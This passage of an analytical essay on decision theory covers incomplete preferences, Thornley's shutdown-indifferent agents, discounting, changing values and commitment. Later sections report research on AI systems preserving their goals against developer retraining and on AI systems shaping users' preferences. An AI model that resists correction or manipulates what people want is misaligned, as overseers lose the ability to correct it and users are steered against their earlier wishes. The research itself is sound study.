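The principle of precaution is hard to accept when the agent is certain what it will do later. An agent that knows it will go through with the charter runs no risk of paying 5 for nothing, so it seems free to start preparing. Gustafsson acknowledges that his result is puzzling in such cases, but replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects. He thinks the natural objection is that someone certain of following a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it later, but this claim contradicts separability.

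### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley rejects separability. He mainly disputes a claim that people working on AI safety have made for about fifteen years, that "coherence theorems" show that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they act as if maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) He examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are about which preferences expected utility can represent, not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain credences expose an agent to bets it is bound to lose, constrain only credences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

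Gustafsson's conclusion rests on premises that one can reasonably deny, so it isn't a theorem in this sense. Thornley suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could adopt a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that had turned down the chance to leave things alone for free wouldn't later abandon its preparations at a loss of 5.

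The policy also works against the four offers. If the agent refuses to fix the charter for free at offer 3, it won't pay 5 to fix it at offer 4. If it refuses to pay 5 at offer 1, it won't pay 10 at offer 2. After refusing offer 1, the agent will therefore either fix the charter for free or leave things alone for free, so it has no reason to pay.

Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if they are transitive and the agent knows its future options and can predict its choices. Suppose the agent passed up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. If the agent preferred B to C, then C would be worse than A too. The agent would have known that passing up A could only lead to something worse, so it wouldn't have done so.

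Gustafsson would say that an option the agent has passed up is a sunk cost and should no longer matter. That is convincing when the agent prefers one of the remaining options, since having missed something better is no reason to choose the worse of what is left. But if there is a gap between the remaining options, the agent's preferences permit either, so it loses nothing by taking the options it passed up into account. The policy lets the past affect the choice, as resolute choice does, but unlike resolute choice it never requires the agent to act against its current preferences.

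Gustafsson and Thornley also address different questions, since Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what capable AI systems will be like. Their dispute affects the other conditions of expected utility theory too, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for those conditions assume that preferences are complete.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a general rule, with proofs. It starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another, then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A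 and C. Ordinary maximality would permit A or C, but Strong Maximality permits only A.

These preferences aren't transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent. This means they contain no cycle in which the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next and at least one strictly higher. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

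Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the rule to plans. At each point in a decision tree, the agent may follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

1. It passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available.
2. No other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the case of the year's preparation, the agent starts with three plans. It rules out "prepare, then abandon" because leaving at once is better, and may follow either of the other two. If it begins to prepare, then at the second choice fixing the charter and abandoning both meet the first condition, because the agent has no preference between them. But abandoning fails the second condition, because the agent ruled it out at the start and didn't rule out fixing the charter. The agent therefore fixes the charter. Overall, it can end up with any outcome except the one that is worse than leaving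 at once.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is "invulnerable", meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The result holds for naive agents that know the whole decision tree. It also holds for uncertain naive agents if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards, and for sophisticated agents even without that condition. For resolute agents the result follows immediately, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the outset.

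The proofs assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, and the proofs about uncertainty also assume that these preferences stay the same over time. Petersen also gives the agent precise credences, so his theorems apply most directly to preference gaps that come from the agent's values. They still cover the preparation case, because the agent learns nothing between its choices and each of its probability functions works like another way of weighing the outcomes. But they don't cover the case of the doubtful adviser from the last section, because the adviser's verdict widens the agent's range of probabilities.

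The rule has an awkward consequence for irreversible acts. Once the agent has begun to prepare, the rule requires it to make the charter permanent rather than give up and accept a certain loss of 5, even though one of its probability functions values making the charter permanent at −25. The agent could have avoided both the certain loss and the risk of a larger one by leaving at once, which the rule also permits. An agent that expects to follow the rule should therefore take as much care over the first step as over the final one.

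### Do the gaps survive?

Some critics think that an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if its preferences were complete. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), describe a system that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. No utility function can represent this, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell treat the system as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto over trades, and argue that the subagents would gain by making agreements that fill the gaps in the system's preferences.

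For example, suppose the system is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If it starts with mushroom, it can swap it for anchovy, and if it starts with anchovy, it can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, it refuses both swaps and ends up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If the subagents agree in advance to accept both swaps, it still ends up with anchovy half the time, but otherwise gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. But the system now acts as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

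Thornley replies that this argument depends on the veto rule. An agent that foresees it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni can follow that plan without acquiring any new preferences. If it doesn't foresee the second swap, it won't know that it missed anything, so it will be under no pressure to change its preferences.

He also argues that filling a gap in advance may not help. Suppose that an agent with a gap between A and B will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing B would later let it get an improved A, and in the other, choosing A would later let it get an improved B. If it chooses A with probability *q*, the chance that it misses an improvement is

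0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5

whatever *q* is. Committing itself to A or to B helps only if it expects one situation more often than the other. Wentworth answers that small decision trees leave out most of the trades an agent might be offered. This seems a fair point, since in a large and varied world the chances will rarely balance exactly. An agent that sets its policy in advance will therefore often have some reason to fill its gaps, though the reason may be weak.

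Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. A complete ranking also wouldn't predict such an agent's choices in general. Suppose an agent will choose either A+ or B from A+, A and B, where A+ is an improved A. A complete ranking could allow for this only by treating A+ and B as equally good. It would then predict that the agent always chooses an improved B over A+, when the agent might choose either.

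Wentworth objects that this moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks one of several plans, perhaps arbitrarily. From then on, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences that fit that plan. The objection is stronger when the choice is permanent. The mule can choose water tomorrow, but an agent that fixes a charter will never face the same choice again. The charter affects the people who live under it in the same way whether or not the agent was also permitted to leave things alone.

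Trammelling can occur if the agent discovers options it hadn't thought of. Suppose it passed up the chance to leave things alone, expecting to have no way out once it started preparing, and then discovers that it can give up after all, at a loss of 5. Petersen's extended rule applies to the whole tree, including the new branch and the option the agent passed up. It rules out giving up because leaving things alone would have been better, so the agent must fix the charter although it has no preference between fixing it and giving up. This seems the wrong result for an irreversible act, because the agent can no longer get the better outcome and wasn't foolish to overlook the possibility of giving up.

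Petersen proves that such effects are limited. If the agent's preferences are transitive and no chance events are involved, it always remains free to choose among options it can't compare, as long as it considers no other option, available or not, better than any of them. He also proves that there are at least as many such options as groups of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the group. For this second result, he assumes that if the agent can compare A with B and B with C, it can compare A with C, which is often false. In the charter example, the agent considers a certain loss of 100 worse than both Fix and Leave, so it can compare the loss with each of them, but it can't compare Fix with Leave.

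### Opaque sweetening

Whether the pizza committee should accept both swaps depends on how an agent with incomplete preferences should compare gambles, a question Caspar Hare raised in 2010. Suppose the agent will toss a fair coin to choose between the liberty charter and the prosperity charter, and somebody offers to add 1 to the value of each charter if the agent switches which one goes with heads and which with tails.

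| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | Liberty | Prosperity |
| Sweetening | Prosperity + 1 | Liberty + 1 |

The second gamble gives the agent the same chances of getting improved versions of the same charters, so the principle of Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer it. But if the coin lands heads, the agent won't prefer the improved prosperity charter to the liberty charter, and if it lands tails, the agent won't prefer the improved liberty charter to the prosperity charter. The principle of Statewise Maximality therefore permits the agent to have no preference between the gambles. The sweetening is "opaque" because the agent doesn't know which charter it will get.

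Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They first consider the objection that the agent may defer to its better-informed self, who won't prefer the sweetened result. They reply that people can't always defer in this way. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but this doesn't make it permissible for her to bet.

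They also argue that someone may prefer a sure option to a gamble even if she doesn't prefer it to any of the gamble's possible outcomes. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another is equally likely to pay $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The second job averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly should prefer the first, even if she can't rank it against either of the second job's possible packages.

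Their direct argument uses the idea of coin-flip indifference. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't care which side of a fair coin gets it X and which gets it Y. They show that this relation is transitive by comparing four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Z | Y |
| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | Y | X |
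| Gamble 4 | Z | X | Y |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that two outcomes are swapped. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. So if the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, it must be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and therefore between the first and the last. Those two gambles differ only in that X and Z are swapped in the first two states, so the agent is also coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

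Let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y poison. The agent can compare each fruit with poison, so it should be coin-flip indifferent between each fruit and the poison. It must then be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it can't compare them. The same reasoning applies to the charters. Swapping the heads and tails results makes no difference, and adding 1 to both is an improvement, so the agent should prefer the sweetened gamble.

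A critic might say that Francis and Gustafsson's step about poison assumes most of what they set out to prove. They reply that the step concerns only outcomes that the agent can compare, and that nobody had questioned reasoning from chances in such cases. Their conclusion also fits the example with weights on liberty and prosperity. The plain gamble is worth 70 and the sweetened one 71 on every weighting, so an agent that compares whole gambles weighting by weighting will prefer the sweetened one.

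If they are right, the pizza committee should choose a policy of accepting both swaps when it doesn't yet know which pizza it will start with. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's argument, at least for an agent that can estimate its chances of being offered each trade. It doesn't show that the agent will fill every gap, because many gaps won't affect any trade it expects.

### Agents that don't resist shutdown

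Thornley wants to use such gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable AI agent that lets people switch it off with a button and doesn't try to stop them from pressing it or make them press it. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer some futures in which it shuts down later to some in which it shuts down earlier, or the reverse, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button. In 2023 Thornley proposed an agent that has ordinary preferences between futures with the same shutdown time and gaps between futures with different shutdown times.

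For example, suppose an agent produces 3 units of something useful if it shuts down after one year and 30 if it shuts down after ten. If it does nothing, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will switch it off after one year. It can use up 1 unit to reduce that chance to 10 per cent. An agent that maximises expected output will resist, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 29 = 26.3 is more than 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7. An agent of Thornley's kind compares the results separately for each shutdown time. Resisting leaves it with 2 instead of 3 after one year, and 29 instead of 30 after ten, so it doesn't resist.

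Gaps alone aren't enough for this, because an agent that chose at random between options it couldn't compare might still press the button or block it. Thornley therefore adds a principle for choices under uncertainty, which roughly requires the agent not to mind shifts of probability between shutdown times. Petersen hasn't proved that his rule is compatible with this principle and Thornley's other requirements, but he sees his results on trammelling as grounds for optimism.

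In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues tried to train very simple agents to behave in this way. Each agent moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed its shutdown. The researchers rewarded it for collecting coins, but reduced the reward whenever it chose a run length it had already chosen in the same series of runs. The agents learned to choose run lengths more or less at random, and still collected coins effectively at whichever length they chose. This is encouraging, but choosing at random on a small grid is very different from accepting shutdown when resistance would be useful.

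Thornley also admits that such an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer Y, it would make choices that it now considers worse. If it instead has a gap between X and Y, its present preferences give it no reason to object to later preferring X, because it would then choose X, which it doesn't now consider worse than Y. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He has suggested training the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

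## What should an agent do when it expects its preferences to change?

An agent with exact credences and complete preferences can still abandon its own plan if its preferences change. Sometimes they change only because time has passed and one of the rewards is now close. In other cases the agent's values change, as when a radical grows conservative with age. Reversals caused by closeness have fairly good remedies. A change of values is harder to deal with, because it is unclear whether the earlier or the later values should guide the decision.

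### Reversals caused by discounting

Suppose an agent can have either 100 units of utility on day 30 or 150 on day 33, and it divides each future utility by 1 plus the delay in days. On day 0, the earlier reward is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the later one 150/34, or about 4.4, so the agent plans to wait for the 150. But on day 30, the earlier reward is worth 100 and the later one 150/4, or 37.5, so the agent takes the 100. The agent values the two rewards equally on day 25 and prefers the smaller one after that, though it has learned nothing new about either.

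According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount the future in ways that reverse their preferences. In its example, someone always means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time she could make a payment.

An agent that discounts at a constant rate avoids the problem. If each day of delay takes off 10 per cent, a delay of three days reduces 150 to about 109, so the agent prefers the later reward on day 0 and still prefers it on day 30. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) showed that people who discount by distance in time will in general keep to their original plans only if the rate is constant. Giving extra weight to a particular date does not cause the problem. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is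 her birthday has the same reason to do so however near the day is.

In Strotz's model, a person spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. Suppose she has 77 to spend over three years, and her utility each year is the logarithm of what she spends. She then does best to divide the money in proportion to the weight she gives each year. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, she plans to spend 44, 22 and 11. A year later she has 33 left, weights the remaining years 1 and 1/2, and again chooses 22 and 11. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, she plans to spend 42, 21 and 14, but a year later she weights the remaining years 1 and 1/2 and divides the remaining 35 into about 23.3 and 11.7.

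Discounting of this kind could make the agent with the charter act too soon. Suppose that a year's study would settle whether the charter is good, so that waiting is worth 70 and Fix is worth 60, and that the agent divides utilities by 1 plus the delay in years. Ten years in advance, studying first is worth 70/12, or about 5.8, and Fix is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, so the agent plans to do the study. When the time comes to choose, studying first is worth 70/2, or 35, and Fix is worth 60, so the agent makes the charter permanent at once. Unlike a person who spends too much one month and can save more the next, the agent cannot make up for its mistake later.

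Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that such reversals need not be short-sighted. They claim that a properly forward-looking agent must care about its overall well-being in every future period, not just its momentary pleasure then, and that any such agent will be inconsistent over time. For example, suppose that someone's well-being in year 3 is simply her pleasure that year. In year 2 it is her pleasure plus half her well-being in year 3, and in year 1 it is her pleasure plus half her well-being in year 2 and a quarter of her well-being in year 3. In year 1 she gives the pleasures of years 2 and 3 equal weight. Year 2's pleasure gets a weight of a half, and year 3's gets a quarter directly and another quarter through her well-being in year 2. When year 2 arrives, she gives that year's pleasure twice the weight of year 3's.

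### Commitment and consistent planning

Strotz described two strategies for people who know they will change their minds. They can precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. His examples include savings clubs that pay poor returns and his own choice to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which earned him less interest. On day 0, the agent in the example should be willing to give up as much as 40 of the 150 to make sure it waits, since 110/34 is still slightly more than 100/31. If it can't bind itself, it can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which is the sophisticated choice described in the first section.

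Strotz thought people would precommit far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. A binding commitment protects the agent from its own impatience but reduces its option value, so the agent has to decide which matters more.

It also needs a reason to side with its view on day 0 rather than its view on day 30. Strotz suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide resources between future dates when none of those dates is close. By this test, the agent should follow the preference it has before day 25. Strotz offered this only as a practical suggestion. He thought that, in principle, a person over time is like an endless series of different people, and that comparing their claims is as hard as comparing those of strangers.

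### For and against resolute choice

A resolute agent decides on day 0 to wait for the 150 and then does so. It ends up with more than a sophisticated agent that gives up 40 to bind itself, and more than a naive agent that plans to wait but then takes the 100. Edward McClennen defended this policy in a 1990 book, as part of an argument that the theory of rational choice settles less than many people suppose. He and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best overall, even when it leads to an act that serves those concerns less well than another act would.

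Strotz had already rejected this. In his view, it isn't rational to keep to a plan just because it used to be the best one. On day 30, the resolute agent gives up 100 for something it values at 37.5. The advantages of being a resolute agent don't obviously give it a reason to make this trade, because it can't change what sort of agent it was on day 0.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the objection. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon you will already have been paid or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Gauthier and McClennen say that if you did well to adopt the plan to drink, you should drink. Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that a disposition can be worth having even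 though some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

Michael Bratman's defence of planning is more modest and, I think, more widely acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an agent should normally stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and should consider how it will view its choice once the plan is over. An agent that takes the 100 on day 30 will probably wish by day 40 that it had waited, so it has a reason to wait. An agent that leaves the toxin alone will not later wish it had drunk it, so it has no similar reason to drink.

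Regret isn't a perfect guide, as Bratman accepts. People tend to care more about future pleasures than past ones. Someone who chooses a long massage today over a short one next month may therefore regret it next week, even though he chose the greater pleasure, because the long massage will be over and the short one would still be ahead.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is needed. Someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo never loses much by surfing for another second. She only has to stop in time to finish the memo, not necessarily at the moment she planned. This seems right for memos and diets, where no single lapse is decisive, but it doesn't help with the charter, which one lapse makes permanent.

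Bratman's argument is strongest when the agent's underlying concerns stay the same. If the agent's values change permanently, it may later be relieved that it broke the plan, in which case the appeal to regret fails.

### The nobleman and his later self

Derek Parfit's best-known example of such a change concerns a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will one day inherit vast estates. Pettigrew (2018) retells the story in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calling the nobleman Pyotr and his wife Anna. Pyotr signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies, and arranges that only Anna can cancel it. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, Pyotr has lost his ideals, and when his father dies he asks Anna to cancel the document.

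Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because people can usually release us from promises we made to them. He argues that, in an ethically important sense, the older man is not the person Anna made her promise to. This depends on how closely the two selves are connected by memories, beliefs, aims and the like, which is a matter of degree.

The same idea can be turned against the young man. Parfit (1973) holds in *Later selves and moral principles* that weak connections between a person's earlier and later selves also make earlier commitments less binding on the later self. If the older nobleman is nearly a different person, the younger one is giving away an estate that somebody else will inherit. Most readers approve of giving land to peasants, which makes the example more persuasive. Suppose instead that a selfish young man tied up his estate so that he could never give it away,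 and then became generous. Few people would want Anna to hold him to the selfish plan. Our reaction to Parfit's case may therefore depend more on which values we think are better than on which came first.

Pyotr sees the change coming and does not want it, but people also choose changes of this kind deliberately. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) uses "opting" to mean making a big personal decision that will transform the person who makes it, in contrast to being converted or drifting. Such decisions are difficult for decision theory because it evaluates both options by one set of values, when the choice will help determine which values the person has.

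L. A. Paul adds that people often can't know in advance what the new life would be like. Someone without children may not know how much she would value being a parent. According to the Oxford University Press article on these choices, becoming a parent may also make her value parenthood more, by enough to outweigh everything she now dislikes about it. Paul suggests that she could decide by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like. Wanting to find out may justify having a child, but it is a poor reason to make other people live under a permanent charter.

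### Giving weight to past and future selves

Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose members are her selves at different times, with her present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own credences, which are based on the most evidence available so far, but should average the utilities of all the selves. The value of an act *a* is then

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · Σ αᵢ · uᵢ(*a*, *s*)

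Here P(*s* | *a*) is her present credence in state *s* if she does *a*, uᵢ is the utility function she has at time *i* in that state, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Each state includes the values she would have in it, so she can treat uncertainty about her future values like any other uncertainty.

Equal weights, though simplest, make it too attractive to change one's values instead of the world. Suppose an activist has three selves: past, present and future. If she fights oppression, all three will give the resulting world a utility of 4. If she trains herself to approve of oppression, her past and present selves will give the unreformed world 2, but her future self will give it 9. The average is 4 if she fights and about 4.3 if she trains herself to approve, so under equal weights she should choose the training.

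Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to the present ones. Weight may also depend on how much two selves share psychologically, and on whether one made sacrifices for the other. In one example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which all her selves would value at 6, and joining the police. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2, but training would lead her future self to value it at 18. She should join the police only if that future self gets more than (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or a quarter, of the weight.

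In another example, close to Parfit's, Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that after he retires he will want his children to have it. Pettigrew thinks he should make the promise. If the weight given to a later self's preferences depended only on distance in time, a later self that opposed the gift strongly enough would always outweigh his present self. If the weight also depends on how close the later self's values are to his present ones, a more extreme later self gets less weight, and Fernando can ignore it.

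This keeps Fernando's future greed from determining his present decision, but it protects bad values equally well. A cruel young man would give little weight to the kind old man he might become. The averages also require a common scale for the utilities of different selves. As the first section explained, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, and multiplying all of a later self's utilities by ten has much the same effect as giving that self more weight. Pettigrew discusses several ways of matching the scales, but the result depends on which one the agent adopts.

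He also warns against choosing something because you expect to be glad you did. Suppose you must choose between two set menus. The first includes lemon sorbet and a pill that makes you love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second includes chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes you hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less. If you take the second menu, you will be glad you got the ice cream rather than the sorbet, and if you take the first, you will wish you had got the ice cream. The first menu is still obviously better, because you will love what you eat. Similarly, if people brought up under a permanent charter come to approve of it, this may show only that the charter shaped their values.

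### Do only present preferences count?

On a simpler view, an agent should act on what it wants now. Its past and future preferences matter only if it now cares about them. Strotz comes close to this view when he says that it is rational today to drop yesterday's plan and to try to control what one will do tomorrow. On this view, Pyotr is right to sign the document when he is young and right to ask Anna to cancel it when he is older.

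One of Pettigrew's cases seems to count against the view. Erik can pay his pension scheme £50 to send him to a theme park when he is ninety. He loves rollercoasters now but expects to dislike them by then. It would be silly to book the trip just because he would enjoy it today. A defender can answer that Erik now wants enjoyment, which the trip won't give him. But if Erik doesn't care about himself at ninety, the defender must accept that he makes no mistake by booking. Pettigrew's rule might also allow the booking, since Erik's present self sets the weights and may give little weight to such a distant self.

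Pyotr's case is different because he wants the peasants to have the land, whether or not he will be pleased about it later. The agent with the charter is more like Pyotr than Erik if it cares about the people who will live under the charter. It has no reason to give up on them merely because it expects to stop caring, but it does have reason to consider whether that change might be justified.

### Acting before one's values change

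Waiting is worth 80 − 10 = 70 if the agent's values stay the same. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that years in power will change its values, so that it declines a charter that is good by its present standards. Waiting is then worth

80(1 − *q*) − 10

Fix is worth 60, so the agent should make the charter permanent at once if *q* is above 12.5 per cent. If the agent's new values would also lead it to impose a bad charter, waiting is worth 70 − 100*q*, so the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

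These figures leave out what the later self would want. If the agent gives its later values a weight *w*, and its later self would value the good charter at −100 after a change in values, the good charter is worth 100(1 − 2*w*) in the cases where the change happens. The threshold for *q* then becomes 12.5 per cent divided by (1 − 2*w*). This assumes that the change would happen even if the agent had already fixed the charter, and that the two selves' utilities are comparable. The threshold doubles to 25 per cent with a weight of 0.25 and rises to 62.5 per cent with a weight of 0.4. Above a weight of about 0.44, no value of *q* is high enough to justify fixing the charter early.

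Suppose the agent's values would change only because it waited. If it fixed the charter now, the dissenting later self would never exist. Under Pettigrew's rule, no one's objections would then count against Fix, and the threshold would return to 12.5 per cent, which is a suspiciously convenient result.

The agent may also expect its later values to be better informed. For instance, after some years of meeting the people it governs, it might understand what the charter would do to them. Let *r* be the chance that, if its values change, the new ones are right and the charter it now calls good really deserves −100. This possibility lowers the value of fixing the charter now to 60 − 160*qr*. It doesn't affect the value of waiting, because the agent would decline the charter anyway if its values changed.

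There is a further option that the comparison between Fix and Wait leaves out. The agent could wait for the result of the study but bind itself now to follow it, judging the charter by its present standards. This is worth 70 − 160*qr*. If *q* is 0.3, the values are:

| Chance that the new values are right | Fix now | Bind itself to the study's result | Wait and stay free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 46 |
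| 0.25 | 48 | 58 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 34 | 46 |

The agent always does better by 10 if it binds itself to the result than if it fixes the charter now, since it gets the same protection from its later self and also finds out whether the charter is bad. So fear of changing its mind is a good reason to act irreversibly early only if the agent can't bind itself in this more limited way. Whether it should bind itself at all depends on whether *r* is below one half.

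The agent can't estimate *r* by comparing its new values with its present ones, because every change looks like a mistake by that standard. It can instead consider what would cause the change. It has good reason to bind itself if its values would change because flatterers surrounded it and nobody dared to disagree, but a change that came from listening to people it had ignored would be more like learning. Years in power could easily change its values in both ways.

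### When an AI system would protect its goals

An AI system may face a sharper version of this problem, because it or its developers might be able to rewrite its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it judges possible changes by its current one and changes it only for a strict improvement.

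In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when this argument fails. In their model, each time the agent acts, it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

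Suppose that the program expects an average utility of 0.6 if it goes on playing, and that it will stop trying to win if it uses the command. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

| How the program evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
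| By its present goal, foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 0.6 | 0 |

In the top row, the agent uses the command. In the middle row, it has no preference, so it may change its goal by accident. It has a reason to leave its goal alone only in the bottom row. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its present utility function. They prove that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying, whereas earlier work had shown only that at least one optimal policy is. The agent can still accept changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as faster code.

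"Harmless" here means that the agent won't corrupt its own goals. If its developers gave it the wrong goal, the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop them from correcting the mistake. In the charter example, *q* could be the chance that developers retrain the system so that it no longer wants the charter. If *q* was above 12.5 per cent, a system in the bottom row would then have a reason to make the charter permanent before they could retrain it. It would treat *r* as 0, because it evaluates everything by its present utility function and doesn't allow for the possibility that this function is mistaken. The model describes idealised agents that can modify themselves at will, so it supports claims about what certain goals would give a system reason to do, not predictions about any particular system.

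### When an AI system can change what people want

Developers often try to make AI systems act on people's preferences, but those preferences can change too, sometimes because of the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than improving her diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

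To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the model of repeated choice from an earlier section. At each step *t*, the person has a cognitive state θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she evaluates what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state she could reach.

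In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want this, and evaluates the first step at −100. Once he believes the theories, he evaluates each further step of the same kind at 100. The system's behaviour depends on whose evaluations it maximises:

- *Real-time reward*, Σ R(θₜ): each step counts as Bob evaluates it at the time. Over three steps, influencing him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and for any period longer than two steps the best policy is always to influence him.
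- *Initial reward*, Σ R(θ₀): every step counts as Bob would have evaluated it at the start. The system then leaves him alone if he begins as his ordinary self. But if he already believes the theories when training begins, it keeps showing them to him for good.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The common method of learning a person's preferences first and then training a system to satisfy them can be understood as using initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way might make its user's old preferences permanent without anybody deciding that it should, by continuing to encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorsed at the start but would otherwise have come to question.

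They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings. Making the system plan over a shorter period helps in some cases but creates new incentives to influence people in others. We also can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. If we keep Bob's figures but change the story so that the influence helps him instead of misleading him, the influence can seem desirable.

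Governments have a similar problem when they "nudge" people, or steer them towards an option without forbidding the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein later worried that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, a problem Pettigrew (2022) takes up in *Nudging for changing selves*. An AI system that waited for public approval before making a charter permanent could pass the same test by changing the public's values. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count. However, the person being helped can later refuse much of that help.

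## Should an agent keep a commitment made before it knew the possibilities?

Suppose a rival is about to impose a permanent charter that the agent values at −100. The agent commits itself to making its own charter permanent next year, and the rival gives up. Months later, the agent realises that officials might reinterpret its charter, and gives this a credence of 0.2. On the figures used earlier, Fix is then worth −32, so dropping the charter, which is worth 0, now looks better. But the rival wouldn't have given up if he had expected the agent to back out after such a discovery. The agent therefore has some reason to keep the commitment, even though it didn't know about a serious danger when it committed.

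### The race to commit

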